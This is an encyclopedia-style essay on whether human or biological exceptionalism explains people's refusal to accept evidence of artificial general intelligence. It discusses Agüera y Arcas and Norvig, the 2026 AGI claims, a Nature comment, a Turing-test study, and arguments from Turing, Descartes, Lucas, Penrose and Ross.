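# Human and biological exceptionalism as a reason to reject evidence of artificial general intelligence

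## What the charge of exceptionalism says

In debates about artificial intelligence, human exceptionalism is the view that general intelligence, or real understanding, belongs to humans alone. Biological exceptionalism is the view that intelligence requires life, or a living body or brain, and therefore that no present kind of computer can have it. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued in the *Noema* article *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023) that generally intelligent machines already existed. They said that one reason so many people would not admit this was devotion to one or other of these views.

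Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that is competent at most kinds of cognitive task, usually measured against humans. Some definitions require far more than others. The two men had in mind large language models (LLMs) such as ChatGPT. An LLM is a neural network that engineers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to follow instructions and solve tasks.

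### The claim that AGI had already arrived

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig claimed that the models of 2023 were general, while conceding that they invented scholarly citations, repeated the biases in their training data and made mistakes in simple arithmetic. Earlier AI systems were narrow. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, only diagnosed bacterial infections and recommended treatment, and IBM's Deep Blue only played chess. An LLM can write stories, summarise documents, translate between dozens of languages and write computer code. Most important to their case, it can also take on tasks that its designers never thought of. A user describes a new task in the prompt, or shows the model a few worked examples, and the model does the task with no further training. Researchers call this in-context learning.

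Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compare the LLMs of 2023 with ENIAC, the electronic computer of 1945. ENIAC was slow and unreliable compared with later computers, but its programmers could give it sequences, loops and conditions of their own choosing, and people now recognise it as the first general-purpose electronic computer. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig expect people to reach a similar verdict on those LLMs some decades from now.

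They say that a leading model performs competently at nearly any information task that humans can do, that someone can pose and answer in ordinary language, and that has a measurable result. These limits exclude work such as plumbing and nursing, which nobody can pose and answer entirely in words. A reader who thinks general intelligence has to include such work can reject the conclusion without holding any view about whether humans or living creatures are special.

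Agüera y Arcas still held this view three years later. He told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), that AGI arrived when machines began to have language. He argues that predicting the next word of a text takes extensive knowledge of the world as well as grammar, so a system that masters language also gains a much broader capacity. Musser adds that generality is separate from level of skill, since a pocket calculator has superhuman skill in a narrow domain and the first LLMs were general despite being barely articulate.

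### Four reasons for reluctance

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig thought four things explained why most commentators in 2023 would not call these systems AGI. They respected one of these, a healthy scepticism about metrics. A person who passes a law exam usually knows plenty of law that the exam did not cover. A developer may have tuned a model to exactly the kind of question on the exam, in which case the same mark is much weaker evidence of wider knowledge. Fluency also misleads, because people tend to assume that whoever writes good sentences is intelligent.

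Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also blame loyalty to rival theories of how intelligence works. Their examples are the linguist Noam Chomsky and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who thinks that a robust system needs machinery for manipulating symbols. They ask whether any such criticism specifies how a machine must work or predicts what it will fail to do. When critics describe AI as a mere repackaging of human intelligence, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig suspect that they are worried about livelihoods, and complain that they confuse what AGI is with what it ought to be.

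The remaining reason is exceptionalism. They write that sceptics who are not persuaded by metrics may be "unwilling to accept any empirical evidence of AGI". This reluctance can come from a desire to keep something special about the human spirit, much as people were once slow to accept that the Earth is not the centre of the universe and that humans are not at the top of a "great chain of being", the old ranking of everything from lowest to highest. Later they add that ruling out intelligence in nonbiological systems in advance, because such systems are "just algorithms", seems arbitrary and rests on untestable spiritual beliefs.

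The charge of exceptionalism combines two accusations, that no result would change the sceptic's mind and that the sceptic wants humans to stay special. Either can be true without the other. A philosopher might hold on conceptual grounds that understanding requires a living body, so that no test score could show it in a machine, and not care about human status at all. Someone else might badly want humans to stay special but still change their mind once a machine did what they had said no machine could do.

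The charge's starting point is also weaker than it seems. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig begin with people who are not persuaded by metrics, but a few paragraphs earlier they themselves give good reasons not to be persuaded by some metrics. Whether someone who discounts a score is an exceptionalist therefore depends on why that person discounts it. Although Agüera y Arcas and Norvig name Chomsky and Marcus as defenders of rival theories, they name nobody as an exceptionalist. Their hedges ("may be", "can be") are reasonable, but the reader has to guess whom they mean.

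"Exceptionalism" is mostly a critic's label, and few of the people given it describe themselves that way. They are more likely to say that thinking depends on having a body to keep alive, or that the human intellect grasps things in a way that no mechanism could. They support these positions with arguments, and calling someone "devoted" to exceptionalism does not answer the premises of those arguments, though it may be a fair description of some of the people who make them.

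### Human and biological exceptionalism are different views

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig write "human (or biological) exceptionalism", as though the difference mattered little. It does matter little for computers, which are neither human nor alive, but the two views differ in other cases.

Suppose divers found a species of octopus that taught its young, did arithmetic and argued with the divers in a sign language. A human exceptionalist would have to deny that the octopus was intelligent in the full sense, or give up the view. A biological exceptionalist could accept that it was intelligent, because it is alive and has a body and a brain.

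If the octopus were replaced by an equally talkative alien that is born, feeds, grows and dies, but whose chemistry is based on silicon instead of carbon, biological exceptionalists would disagree among themselves. Those who think intelligence requires being alive would count the alien as intelligent, while those who think it requires nerve cells like ours would not. To judge the alien, a biological exceptionalist has to say whether the requirement concerns the substrate, which is the material a system is made of, such as neurons or silicon chips, or concerns living, which is something an organism does.

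The main opposing view in the philosophy of mind is functionalism, which defines a mental capacity by what it does in a system, whatever the system is made of. A clock, for example, is a clock because it keeps time, whether it runs on a pendulum, a spring or a quartz crystal. A functionalist therefore asks the same questions about an octopus, an alien and a computer. Functionalists need not believe that present machines are intelligent. Two systems can reach the same answer through very different processes, so many functionalists would want to examine an LLM's processes before deciding, and they could conclude that the right ones are missing.

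The best-known test based on behaviour alone is the Turing test, which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950 as the "imitation game". A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Typing hides the body, so the judge has only the conversation to go on. Functionalists consider this roughly fair, if incomplete, but biological exceptionalists think whether the candidate has a biological body is the one fact that settles the matter, and the test hides it.

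### Intelligence, consciousness and moral worth

The charge of exceptionalism, as applied to AGI, is about intelligence. People often confuse the claim that machines cannot be intelligent with the claims that machines cannot be conscious and that humans have a special moral worth. Someone can believe that machines will never be conscious, or that humans matter in a way that machines never will, and still accept all the evidence that a machine is intelligent.

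The programmer Manton Reece, for example, is a firm exceptionalist about consciousness but not about intelligence. In a blog post, *Reaching AGI* (2026), he writes that within a single year AI went from helping him with his code to writing better code than he can, and he expects it to become smarter than people. He also says that no change in technology will alter his belief that computation can never produce consciousness or a soul.

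Moral worth is just as easy to separate from intelligence. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said that people are valuable because they are human and have feelings, not just because they can do tasks. The interview came out the same week he told reporters that he believed AGI was here. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig agree that there is something special about humanity, and write that we should celebrate it without confusing it with general intelligence.

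Agüera y Arcas and Norvig keep consciousness out of the question because nobody knows how to measure it in an intelligent system, or how to verify or falsify that it is there. Asking the system does not help, because people who believe in AI sentience will accept a yes and people who do not will call it parroting. The answer also depends on how the developers trained the model. OpenAI and Google, for example, had trained their chatbots at the time, ChatGPT and Bard, to reply that they were not conscious. Some researchers have proposed measures of consciousness, but Agüera y Arcas and Norvig object that these depend either on unfalsifiable theories or on signs specific to human brains. Intelligence, however, can be tested, and the number of tests grows every year.

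Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also discuss agency, because people sometimes say that a real AGI would need it and that agency entails consciousness. A screwdriver has a purpose, but the agency belongs to whoever makes or uses it. The same seems true of a program that only recognises printed characters. An LLM that can attempt any task a user puts into words, and can write prompts for itself, is harder to dismiss as a mere tool. If agency entails consciousness, then either such models are conscious or we should stop saying that they act. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig see this as a reason to doubt that agency entails consciousness.

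Their most direct argument is that no account of consciousness, however rigorous, would change a system's measured competence at any task, so it is hard to see why a definition of AGI should mention consciousness. This works if intelligence is competence at tasks, but not against someone who thinks that intelligence includes understanding and that understanding requires some experience of what one's words are about. Such a person can agree that the scores would stay the same but deny that they settle whether the system is intelligent.

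Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also blur the distinction between intelligence and consciousness when they use the phrase "intelligent or conscious" in calling it arbitrary to rule out nonbiological minds in advance. They say no test can settle the question of consciousness, so a person who says a machine is conscious is in no better position than a person who denies it. Their complaint about refusing evidence therefore applies only to intelligence, for which they say there is evidence.

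People still mix these ideas. Agüera y Arcas told Musser in 2026 that many people who say "AGI" now mean either superintelligence, which goes well beyond the human level, or something to do with a soul or consciousness. Two people can therefore agree about everything a machine can do and still disagree about whether AGI exists.

### The declarations of 2026

The dispute became harder to avoid in September 2026, when leading figures at OpenAI and Nvidia said that AGI had arrived. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. According to Fried, in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Brockman told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, left users to decide for themselves, and closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Within days Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also said that AGI had arrived, as Revell reported in *Nvidia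 CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026). OpenAI had trained Astra on Nvidia's chips. By the middle of the month Brockman had repeated his claim to the investment firm a16z, according to Sina, in *OpenAI联合创始人布罗克曼：人类已迈入通用人工智能时代* (2026).

Neither man said what would count as AGI. The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, examined both statements in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) and found no definition, test or threshold of evidence in either. Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026) quotes Brockman calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept" at the briefing. Days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called it "a very poorly defined term", according to the Hindustan Times article *GPT-6 Astra*.

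OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Business Standard noted in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* that the company did not formally claim in its launch materials to have built AGI. The Charter's definition concerns work and autonomy, so a biological exceptionalist could accept that a machine met it and still deny that the machine was intelligent.

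Huang's September declaration was his second of the year, as TechSpot noted in *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. Earlier in 2026 he had offered a modest definition of AGI as an AI agent that creates a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero, according to R&D World in *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026). At that point Brockman thought he was "70 to 80%" of the way to AGI. Others set out a standard before claiming that machines had met it. For example, a 2026 comment in the journal *Nature*, which treeofwoe quotes in *Well, That Happened Fast* (2026), starts by defining AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can.

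Disagreeing with Brockman or Huang is not in itself a sign of exceptionalism, because they stated no standard for their claims, and a person who doubts such a claim has not yet rejected any evidence. The models that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig defended in 2023 got simple sums wrong, which was an easy reason for doubt, but that reason was weakening by the time Brockman and Huang spoke. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Inc. Russia reported that by 27 November the proof had passed a series of independent technical checks, although the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, had not yet recognised it. As machines get better at tasks like this, a flat refusal to call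 them intelligent has to rest more on a view about what intelligence is.

Some people still doubt AI's performance. Elon Musk responded to the proof by declaring that superintelligence had arrived, but he named no model and offered no specific evidence, as El Cronista observed in *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, replied that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, and that no robot came close to what an eight-year-old can do, according to NDTV in *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). A machine could meet LeCun's objection by driving a car in all conditions, so he is a sceptic but not, on this evidence, an exceptionalist of either kind. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, is not an exceptionalist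 either. Inc. Russia reported that he had raised his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, which implies that he thinks AGI has not arrived yet.

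## The case that denial protects human status

The suspicion that people deny machine intelligence to protect human status is as old as the Turing test. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing anticipated several arguments that machines cannot think, including one he called the "heads in the sand" objection: the consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful, so people hope and believe that they cannot. He admitted that people rarely put the argument so openly, but he thought it affected most of those who consider the subject at all. He wrote that we like to believe humans are superior to the rest of creation, and would like it best if they were necessarily superior, because then nothing could displace them. He expected the feeling to be strong in intellectuals, who value the power to think more than other people do and base their belief in human superiority on it. He thought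 the argument too insubstantial to need refuting and suggested that consolation would be more appropriate.

Turing suspected that the same feeling explained the popularity of the theological argument that thinking is a function of the immortal soul, which God gave to every man and woman but not to animals or machines. He replied by asking why an omnipotent God could not give a soul to an elephant or a machine if he saw fit. He later added that people who believed either of these objections "would probably not be interested in any criteria". Agüera y Arcas and Norvig made much the same accusation 73 years later, but Turing was more careful about whom he accused. He expected people who cited mathematical results about the limits of machines to accept his imitation game as a basis for discussion.

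Turing also explained disbelief in a way that has nothing to do with pride. Many people told him, usually without giving reasons, that no machine would ever have a sense of humour, learn from experience or do something really new. He put this down to ordinary induction. A person sees thousands of machines in a lifetime, each useless for anything but one narrow job, and concludes that all machines must be like that. Somebody who has generalised from such a poor sample ought to change their mind on seeing a better machine. But Turing noticed that describing a method by which a machine could do one of these things made little impression on such critics, who thought that any mechanical method must be "really rather base". Today's complaints about moving the goalposts, which means changing the standard for intelligence after a machine has met it, are about a similar reaction.

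### The other-minds argument

Defenders of machine intelligence still rely on Turing's reply to the brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. Jefferson said in a 1949 lecture that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet or a concerto because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and knew that it had written it. Turing answered that, on the most extreme version of this view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine, and that the same reasoning applies to other people. Hardly anyone goes that far. Instead of arguing forever about who thinks, we keep to "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

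The other-minds argument holds that we credit other people with intelligence because of their behaviour, and so should judge machines by the same standard. Nobody can observe another person's thoughts directly, yet we are surely right to believe that other people have them. If their behaviour is what makes this belief reasonable, then it would be equally reasonable to believe the same of a machine that behaved equally well. A critic who rejects this conclusion has to say what, apart from behaviour, supports our belief about other people.

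Turing imagined a demanding oral examination in which a machine defends its own sonnet. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day", and the machine replies that it would not scan. The machine agrees that "a winter's day" would scan, but says nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine answers that people who speak of a winter's day mean a typical one. Examiners use this method to find out whether students understand a subject or have learned it "parrot fashion", and Turing doubted that Jefferson would dismiss a machine that could sustain such answers.

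### The *Nature* comment of 2026

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) is a modern version of this argument. Two philosophers, a data scientist and a linguist, most of them at the University of California San Diego, wrote it as a comment in *Nature*. It defines AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, and concludes that by reasonable standards current LLMs already have general intelligence.

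They treat intelligence as a functional property, as functionalists do, so a biological exceptionalist will get off at this first step.

Chen and colleagues then say that no sharp line separates general intelligence from its absence, and that any exact threshold would be arbitrary. They take a human as a clear case of general intelligence and a pocket calculator as a clear case of its absence. Using these as reference points, they compare systems by breadth and depth. According to Erika Johnson, who described the comment for the university, breadth means ability across several domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work. Depth means strong performance within a domain rather than superficial familiarity with it.

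The choice of humans as the clear case is more contestable than it looks. Chen and colleagues assume that humans have general intelligence and think that Turing would have agreed. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, responding to the Daily Nous post *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, which quotes much of their comment, was not convinced that he would. Turing asks whether machines can think, and he barely uses the word "intelligence" after the title of his paper. *Turing cycles* (2026), another blog reply, criticizes the comment for slipping from "general intelligence" to "AGI". This matters because "AGI" now has other meanings, including OpenAI's definition in terms of economically valuable work.

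A generally intelligent system need not be perfect, since no person is, and it need not master every field, think as humans do, or surpass them. Chen told Johnson that people often confuse general intelligence with superintelligence, and that LLMs have general intelligence insofar as individual humans do. A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* thought this set the bar conveniently low. He argued that we should expect more of an LLM because it has far more data, memory and energy than any person. He likened the reasoning to firing a projectile from a huge cannon, comparing its path with a bird's, and announcing that we have achieved flight. His objection would be a good one if the question were how efficiently a machine uses its resources, but it is less clear why general intelligence should depend on how many resources a system uses.

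Chen and colleagues do not look for a single decisive test. They sort the evidence into three tiers, each harder to reach than the one before:

- Basic literacy and adequate conversation, which they call the Turing-test level.
- Expert performance, such as gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- Superhuman performance, meaning revolutionary scientific breakthroughs of a kind that very few people ever achieve.

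They judged in February 2026 that the best LLMs had reached the expert tier. They do not require a revolutionary breakthrough from machines, because most people never make one. That November, the mathematician Alpöge and Claude announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which may be an early candidate for the superhuman tier, though Claude did not produce it alone.

Chen and colleagues reason from this evidence by inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that best explains all the available evidence. We infer that other people understand from their conversation and the problems they solve, without looking inside their heads, and we usually credit them with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than LLMs have already supplied. The rival hypothesis is that an LLM is a "stochastic parrot", which recombines patterns from its training data without understanding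 them and so must fail on truly new problems. Chen and colleagues complain that whenever an LLM succeeds, defenders of this hypothesis drop the failed prediction and predict failure at something slightly harder, which makes the hypothesis a dogma because they let no result refute it.

The complaint is fair against a critic who keeps making predictions and withdrawing them, because each failure should lower that critic's confidence. But sceptics differ, and some never predicted that the machines would fail. It is not a retreat when one sceptic turns out to be wrong and another keeps doubting for different reasons.

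The philosopher Tim Maudlin is one of these. He pointed out on Daily Nous that a sufficiently large look-up table, which stores a reply to every possible input, could pass any typed test, and nobody would call the table intelligent. Asked whether good enough results alone could ever persuade him, he said they could not. He also rejected the argument that because we judge other people intelligent by how they talk, we should judge machines the same way. When we hear a person talk sensibly, part of our evidence is that we already know the speaker is a human being with a normal human brain. A shopper can tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree, but a glance would no longer be enough if the shopper learned that many people had been making convincing fake fruit.

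Maudlin is right that behaviour is never our only evidence about other people, and this is the weakest point of the other-minds argument. He is also not a biological exceptionalist about materials, because he would find the inference much more plausible for an alien with a silicon chemistry that had evolved somewhat as we did. The look-up table is weaker support for his case. It shows that good answers do not logically guarantee intelligence, but such a table might have to be larger than the visible universe, so no actual computer works that way. Maudlin replies that LLMs prove that an unintelligent system can give mostly good answers without being so large. This assumes that LLMs are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute. His argument is a good reason to study how LLMs produce their answers, but it leaves open what such a study would find.

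Two other replies to the comment came from the philosopher Edward Feser, who holds that only the human intellect can understand, and from Gary Marcus and colleagues, whose doubts do not depend on machines being nonhuman or lifeless.

### Objections that turn on anthropocentric bias

Chen and colleagues answer ten objections. Critics say that LLMs are parrots, have no model of the world, understand only words, have no body, lack agency, have no sense of self, learn inefficiently, hallucinate (state falsehoods with confidence), do not meet the economic demands placed on AGI, and have an intelligence alien to ours.

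Chen and colleagues give several answers that point to a human with the same shortcoming whom we still call intelligent. People have false memories and assert them confidently. A chess master who needed ten years to learn plays as well as one who needed a single year. These examples show that each shortcoming alone is compatible with general intelligence, but they do not show that a system with most of the shortcomings at once is generally intelligent, and no human has that combination.

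In reply to the objection that AI has no body, Chen and colleagues accuse the critics of anthropocentric bias, which means judging a non-human system by human standards without a reason for applying them. They say that people would ascribe intelligence to a disembodied alien that spoke to us by radio, or to a brain kept alive in a vat. The physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and this did not make him less intelligent. Chen and colleagues think that people demand a body only when the candidate is an AI.

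The examples count against the view that an intelligent being must be able to move about. But Hawking had a living body all his life, and full use of it as a child, so his intelligence did not develop without one. Will Conner, another commenter on Daily Nous, thought the charge of bias unfair because he knew of no serious expert who requires a *human* body. Many experts call some molluscs intelligent. He said they require a body because they think general intelligence depends on getting feedback from an environment and adapting to it. That view may be mistaken, but it gives them a reason for the requirement, and bias in the relevant sense means applying a human standard without a reason.

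Chen and colleagues conceded that the LLMs of early 2026 did not form independent goals, and that even coding agents typically acted only when a user set them a task. But they argued that intelligence does not require autonomy. An Oracle of Delphi that accurately answered every question would be intelligent even if it never started anything on its own. Because humans are both intelligent and autonomous, we tend to confuse the two. Conner objected that forming new goals in a new situation might be part of what makes an intelligence *general*, in which case the oracle's intelligence would be of a lesser kind. The oracle example cannot settle this, because people who disagree about whether general intelligence requires goals will also disagree about the oracle.

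Chen and colleagues answer the objection that machine intelligence is alien by pointing out that no species can do everything. Humans cannot control eight arms independently, as an octopus does, but nobody thinks them less intelligent for it. Likewise, an LLM that fails at something any child finds easy may still be generally intelligent. This is a sensible warning against treating one odd failure as decisive, but it fits poorly with their own definition of AGI, which is based on the tasks that humans can do. The philosopher Daniel Story, writing on Daily Nous, found it puzzling to define AGI by reference to human abilities and then call it anthropocentric when a critic mentions an ability that humans have and LLMs lack. The words "almost all" in the definition leave room for some gaps, but the definition requires less with each gap that a defender excuses as alien.

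### What the Turing-test study found

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports a well-controlled experiment for the lowest tier of evidence. It used the three-party version of the test, in which an interrogator questions a human and a machine at the same time. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at their own university, UC San Diego, and 158 people through Prolific, a website that pays research participants. Conversations could last up to five minutes. The analysis covers 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages over 4.2 minutes.

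The machines were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. Some models received a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human, along with information about the game and recent news. Others also received a persona. For the Prolific games, the persona was a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, mostly replies in fewer than five words, leaves out full stops and knows little about the world.

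The table gives each machine's win rate, the share of games in which the interrogator picked it as the human. Random guessing would give 50%.

| Machine | Persona | Overall | Undergraduates | Prolific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 56% | 45% | 65% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 38% | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | No | 23% | 18% | 27% |
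| GPT-4o | No | 21% | 17% | 25% |

In both groups, interrogators chose GPT-4.5 with its persona over the real human significantly more often than chance, and they were right 27% of the time. Turing had predicted that by about the year 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) notes that this figure was a forecast, not the criterion for passing. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) also reports a pass in Finnish, from a smaller experiment in May 2026 for which 66 people registered.

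Without the persona, GPT-4.5 won only 36% of its games. Jones and Bergen still give the model full credit, because they see an LLM's ability to adapt easily to a role as part of what makes it capable. That seems right about its capacity to imitate people, but the result is harder to interpret as evidence of intelligence, because the persona requires the model to appear less knowledgeable than it is. Interrogators preferred small talk and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games. One of the most accurate reasons they gave for identifying a witness as human was that the witness did not know something, so a machine could lose by showing too much knowledge.

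Jones and Bergen call the test a measure of humanlikeness, which is at most indirect evidence of intelligence. ELIZA's results support this view. Interrogators chose it as the human in 23% of its games, some because it was sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect from an AI. The games were also short, and the study neither rewarded interrogators for being right nor specifically recruited experts. Few interrogators tried the most effective ways to catch a machine, such as saying something bizarre or telling it to ignore its instructions.

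The study refutes the claim that no machine could pass for human in a short typed conversation. The argument in *Nature* requires much more than that, and only the expert tier might provide it.

### The comparison with Copernicus and Darwin

Chen and colleagues end by placing AI in a historical series in which Copernicus displaced humans from the centre of the cosmos, Darwin displaced them from a privileged place in nature, and Turing suggested that there might be other ways to be intelligent. Belkin told Johnson that the subject is emotionally charged "because it challenges human exceptionalism and our standing as being uniquely intelligent". Agüera y Arcas has used the comparison again since 2023. In *AI Is Evolving*, he and Manyika describe our "intelligence geocentrism" and suggest that the greatest "Copernican trauma" of the AI era may be finding out how common general, nonhuman intelligence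 is.

The best-known early version of this comparison is a 1917 essay by Sigmund Freud, translated into English as *One of the difficulties of psycho-analysis* (Freud, 1920). Freud wrote that science had wounded humanity's self-love three times. Copernicus struck the cosmological blow, Darwin the biological one, and psychoanalysis the psychological one, by showing that the ego "is not master in its own house". According to Scientific American's *Copernicus, Darwin and Freud*, the physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond had already called Darwin the Copernicus of the organic world in 1882. He did not see Darwin's work as purely humiliating, since he thought Darwin had put man in "his proper place at the head of his brethren".

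Freud used the series to explain why people rejected his own theory. He began by saying that the obstacle was emotional, not intellectual, and concluded that it was "no wonder" that the ego refused to believe in psychoanalysis. He could have made the same argument if his theory were false, because a doctrine that people find humiliating will meet resistance whether or not it is correct.

The popular version of this history is also shaky. Danielson (2001), in *The great Copernican cliché*, argued that scholars before Copernicus saw the centre of the universe as a kind of sump, not a place of honour. Singham (2007), in *The Copernican myths*, built on this work, adding that much of the early resistance came from astronomers and physicists, who had good reasons for it. In Aristotle's physics, heavy things fall because they move towards the centre of the universe. If the Earth was not at the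 centre, nobody could explain why a stone fell to the ground. At first, the new system also predicted the positions of the planets no better than the old one. Tycho Brahe, the leading astronomical observer of his time, rejected a moving Earth because he thought it created more problems than it solved. Johannes Kepler later used Brahe's precise measurements to work out that the planets move in ellipses, and Isaac Newton's theory of gravity supplied the missing physics. Singham dates the story that Copernicus wounded human pride to about 1650, after scientists had accepted that the Earth moves.

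Azaroff (2008), in *Dispelling myths and highlighting history of the heliocentric model*, disputed this revision, replying that Singham had left out facts that favour the traditional account. Some resistance certainly outlasted the evidence, since Singham himself says that the Catholic Church kept its ban on Copernicus until 1822. But Brahe was wrong about the Earth's motion for respectable reasons rather than out of vanity, and somebody who doubts that LLMs are intelligent could be wrong in the same way.

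Even if pride had caused all the earlier resistance, we could infer little about the next case from the series, because it includes only the demotions that turned out to be true. Around 1900 the astronomer Percival Lowell argued that lines on the surface of Mars were canals built by intelligent Martians. If he had been right, humans would have lost their place as the only advanced intelligence in the solar system. People who doubted him may have been glad to keep that place, but they were right that there were no canals.

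Astronomers who argued about whether the Earth moved agreed on what it would mean for it to move, so better measurements and physics could eventually end the argument. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, have to argue for their account of general intelligence as well as for the claim that LLMs satisfy it, and higher test scores can support only the claim about LLMs.

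## The view that only the human intellect can understand

The best-known early human exceptionalist account of intelligence included tests for identifying machines. In part five of the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), the French philosopher René Descartes wrote that we could not tell a machine with the organs and outward shape of a monkey from a real monkey, because monkeys have no reason. He thought we could always detect a machine in human shape by its use of language or its lack of versatility.

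Descartes could imagine a machine that uttered words, and even one that asked what you wanted or cried out depending on where you touched it, but not one that arranged words in new ways to answer the meaning of whatever people said to it, as even the dullest person can. He also thought that a machine might do some things as well as we do or better, but would certainly fail at others. Those failures, he thought, would show that it acted from the arrangement of its parts and not from knowledge.

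Descartes expected this because he thought reason was a universal instrument that works in every kind of situation, whereas a bodily organ needs a particular arrangement for each action. A machine would therefore need a separate part for everything it had to do. He thought it "morally impossible", which then meant impossible for practical purposes, for a machine to contain enough parts to act as we do in all the circumstances of life. He applied the same tests to animals. Magpies and parrots can pronounce words but do not use them to show what they are thinking, while people born deaf and unable to speak invent signs of their own. He concluded that the human soul could not come from matter and that God must have created it specially.

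This kind of exceptionalism leads to predictions, and the one about language has failed. LLMs answer the sense of what people say to them, and two of them passed for human in Jones and Bergen's games. No machine has yet fully passed the test of versatility, which covers all the circumstances of life, including driving in a snowstorm and looking after a toddler. But LLMs have undermined Descartes's reason for expecting machines to fail, because an LLM does not have a separate part for each reply. The same network translates, writes code and picks up new tasks from a few examples, which makes it much closer to a universal instrument than Descartes thought a machine could be.

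A modern follower of Descartes could accept that such machines have some degree of reason, or could decide that flexible conversation never proved that anyone had reason. Descartes would have found it awkward to give up the language test, because he relied on it to argue that other people have minds and animals do not. In a 1649 letter to the English philosopher Henry More, he called speech the only certain sign of thought hidden in a body.

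### The argument from Gödel's theorem

Another way to save Descartes's approach is to find an intellectual task that no machine could ever do. The Oxford philosopher John Lucas argued in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961) that he had found one, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the idea in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Their argument does not rely on God or the soul.

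The argument starts from a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931 about formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules from which a machine could derive theorems one after another. A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial. For any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence of arithmetic, usually called G, which amounts to "this sentence has no proof in the system". If the system could prove G, it would contradict itself. A consistent system therefore cannot prove G, and since that is what G states, G is true.

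Lucas argued that no machine is the equal of a human mind, because any machine that does arithmetic works as a formal system, and for each such machine there is a sentence that it cannot prove but that we can see to be true. Penrose added that mathematical understanding must depend on physical processes in the brain that no computer could simulate. His version does not restrict understanding to humans, because a device that used the same physics might also understand.

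The standard reply is that we can see that G is true only if we know that the system is consistent. Gödel's proof shows that if the system is consistent, then G is true. A reasonably strong system can prove that too, so we have no advantage over it there. We may be confident that a simple system is consistent, but one that matched everything a human mathematician can do would be too complicated for anyone to certify as consistent. It might well contradict itself, since mathematicians make mistakes.

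Turing gave a short version of this reply in 1950. He wrote that people had proved that machines have limits but had only asserted that the human intellect has none. He added that finding a question one machine cannot answer does not show that every machine would fail, since a cleverer one might answer it. Lucas and Penrose still have defenders, but most logicians who have written about their argument reject it. Nobody has identified a piece of mathematics that people can do and machines provably cannot.

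### Ross's argument that machines do not add

James Ross, a philosopher at the University of Pennsylvania, made a much bolder claim. Lucas accepted that machines can do arithmetic and argued only that there are some truths they cannot reach. Ross (1992), in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, denied that machines can add at all. Feser (2013) put the argument into three lines in a blog post, while warning that this greatly oversimplifies it:

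1. All formal thinking is determinate.
2. No physical process is determinate.
3. So no formal thinking is a physical process.

Formal thinking, such as arithmetic and logic, is determinate in Ross's sense if it has one definite form that excludes all incompatible forms. Someone could arrive at sixteen by guessing, but someone who squares four does something that would give the right answer for any number. Logic needs the same definiteness. A person who reasons "if p then q; p; therefore q" reasons validly only if that form leads from truth to truth in every case, including cases that nobody will ever think of. If the reasoning were equally an instance of another form that sometimes led from truth to falsehood, it would not be valid. Ross concludes that the whole form has to be present in a single act of thought.

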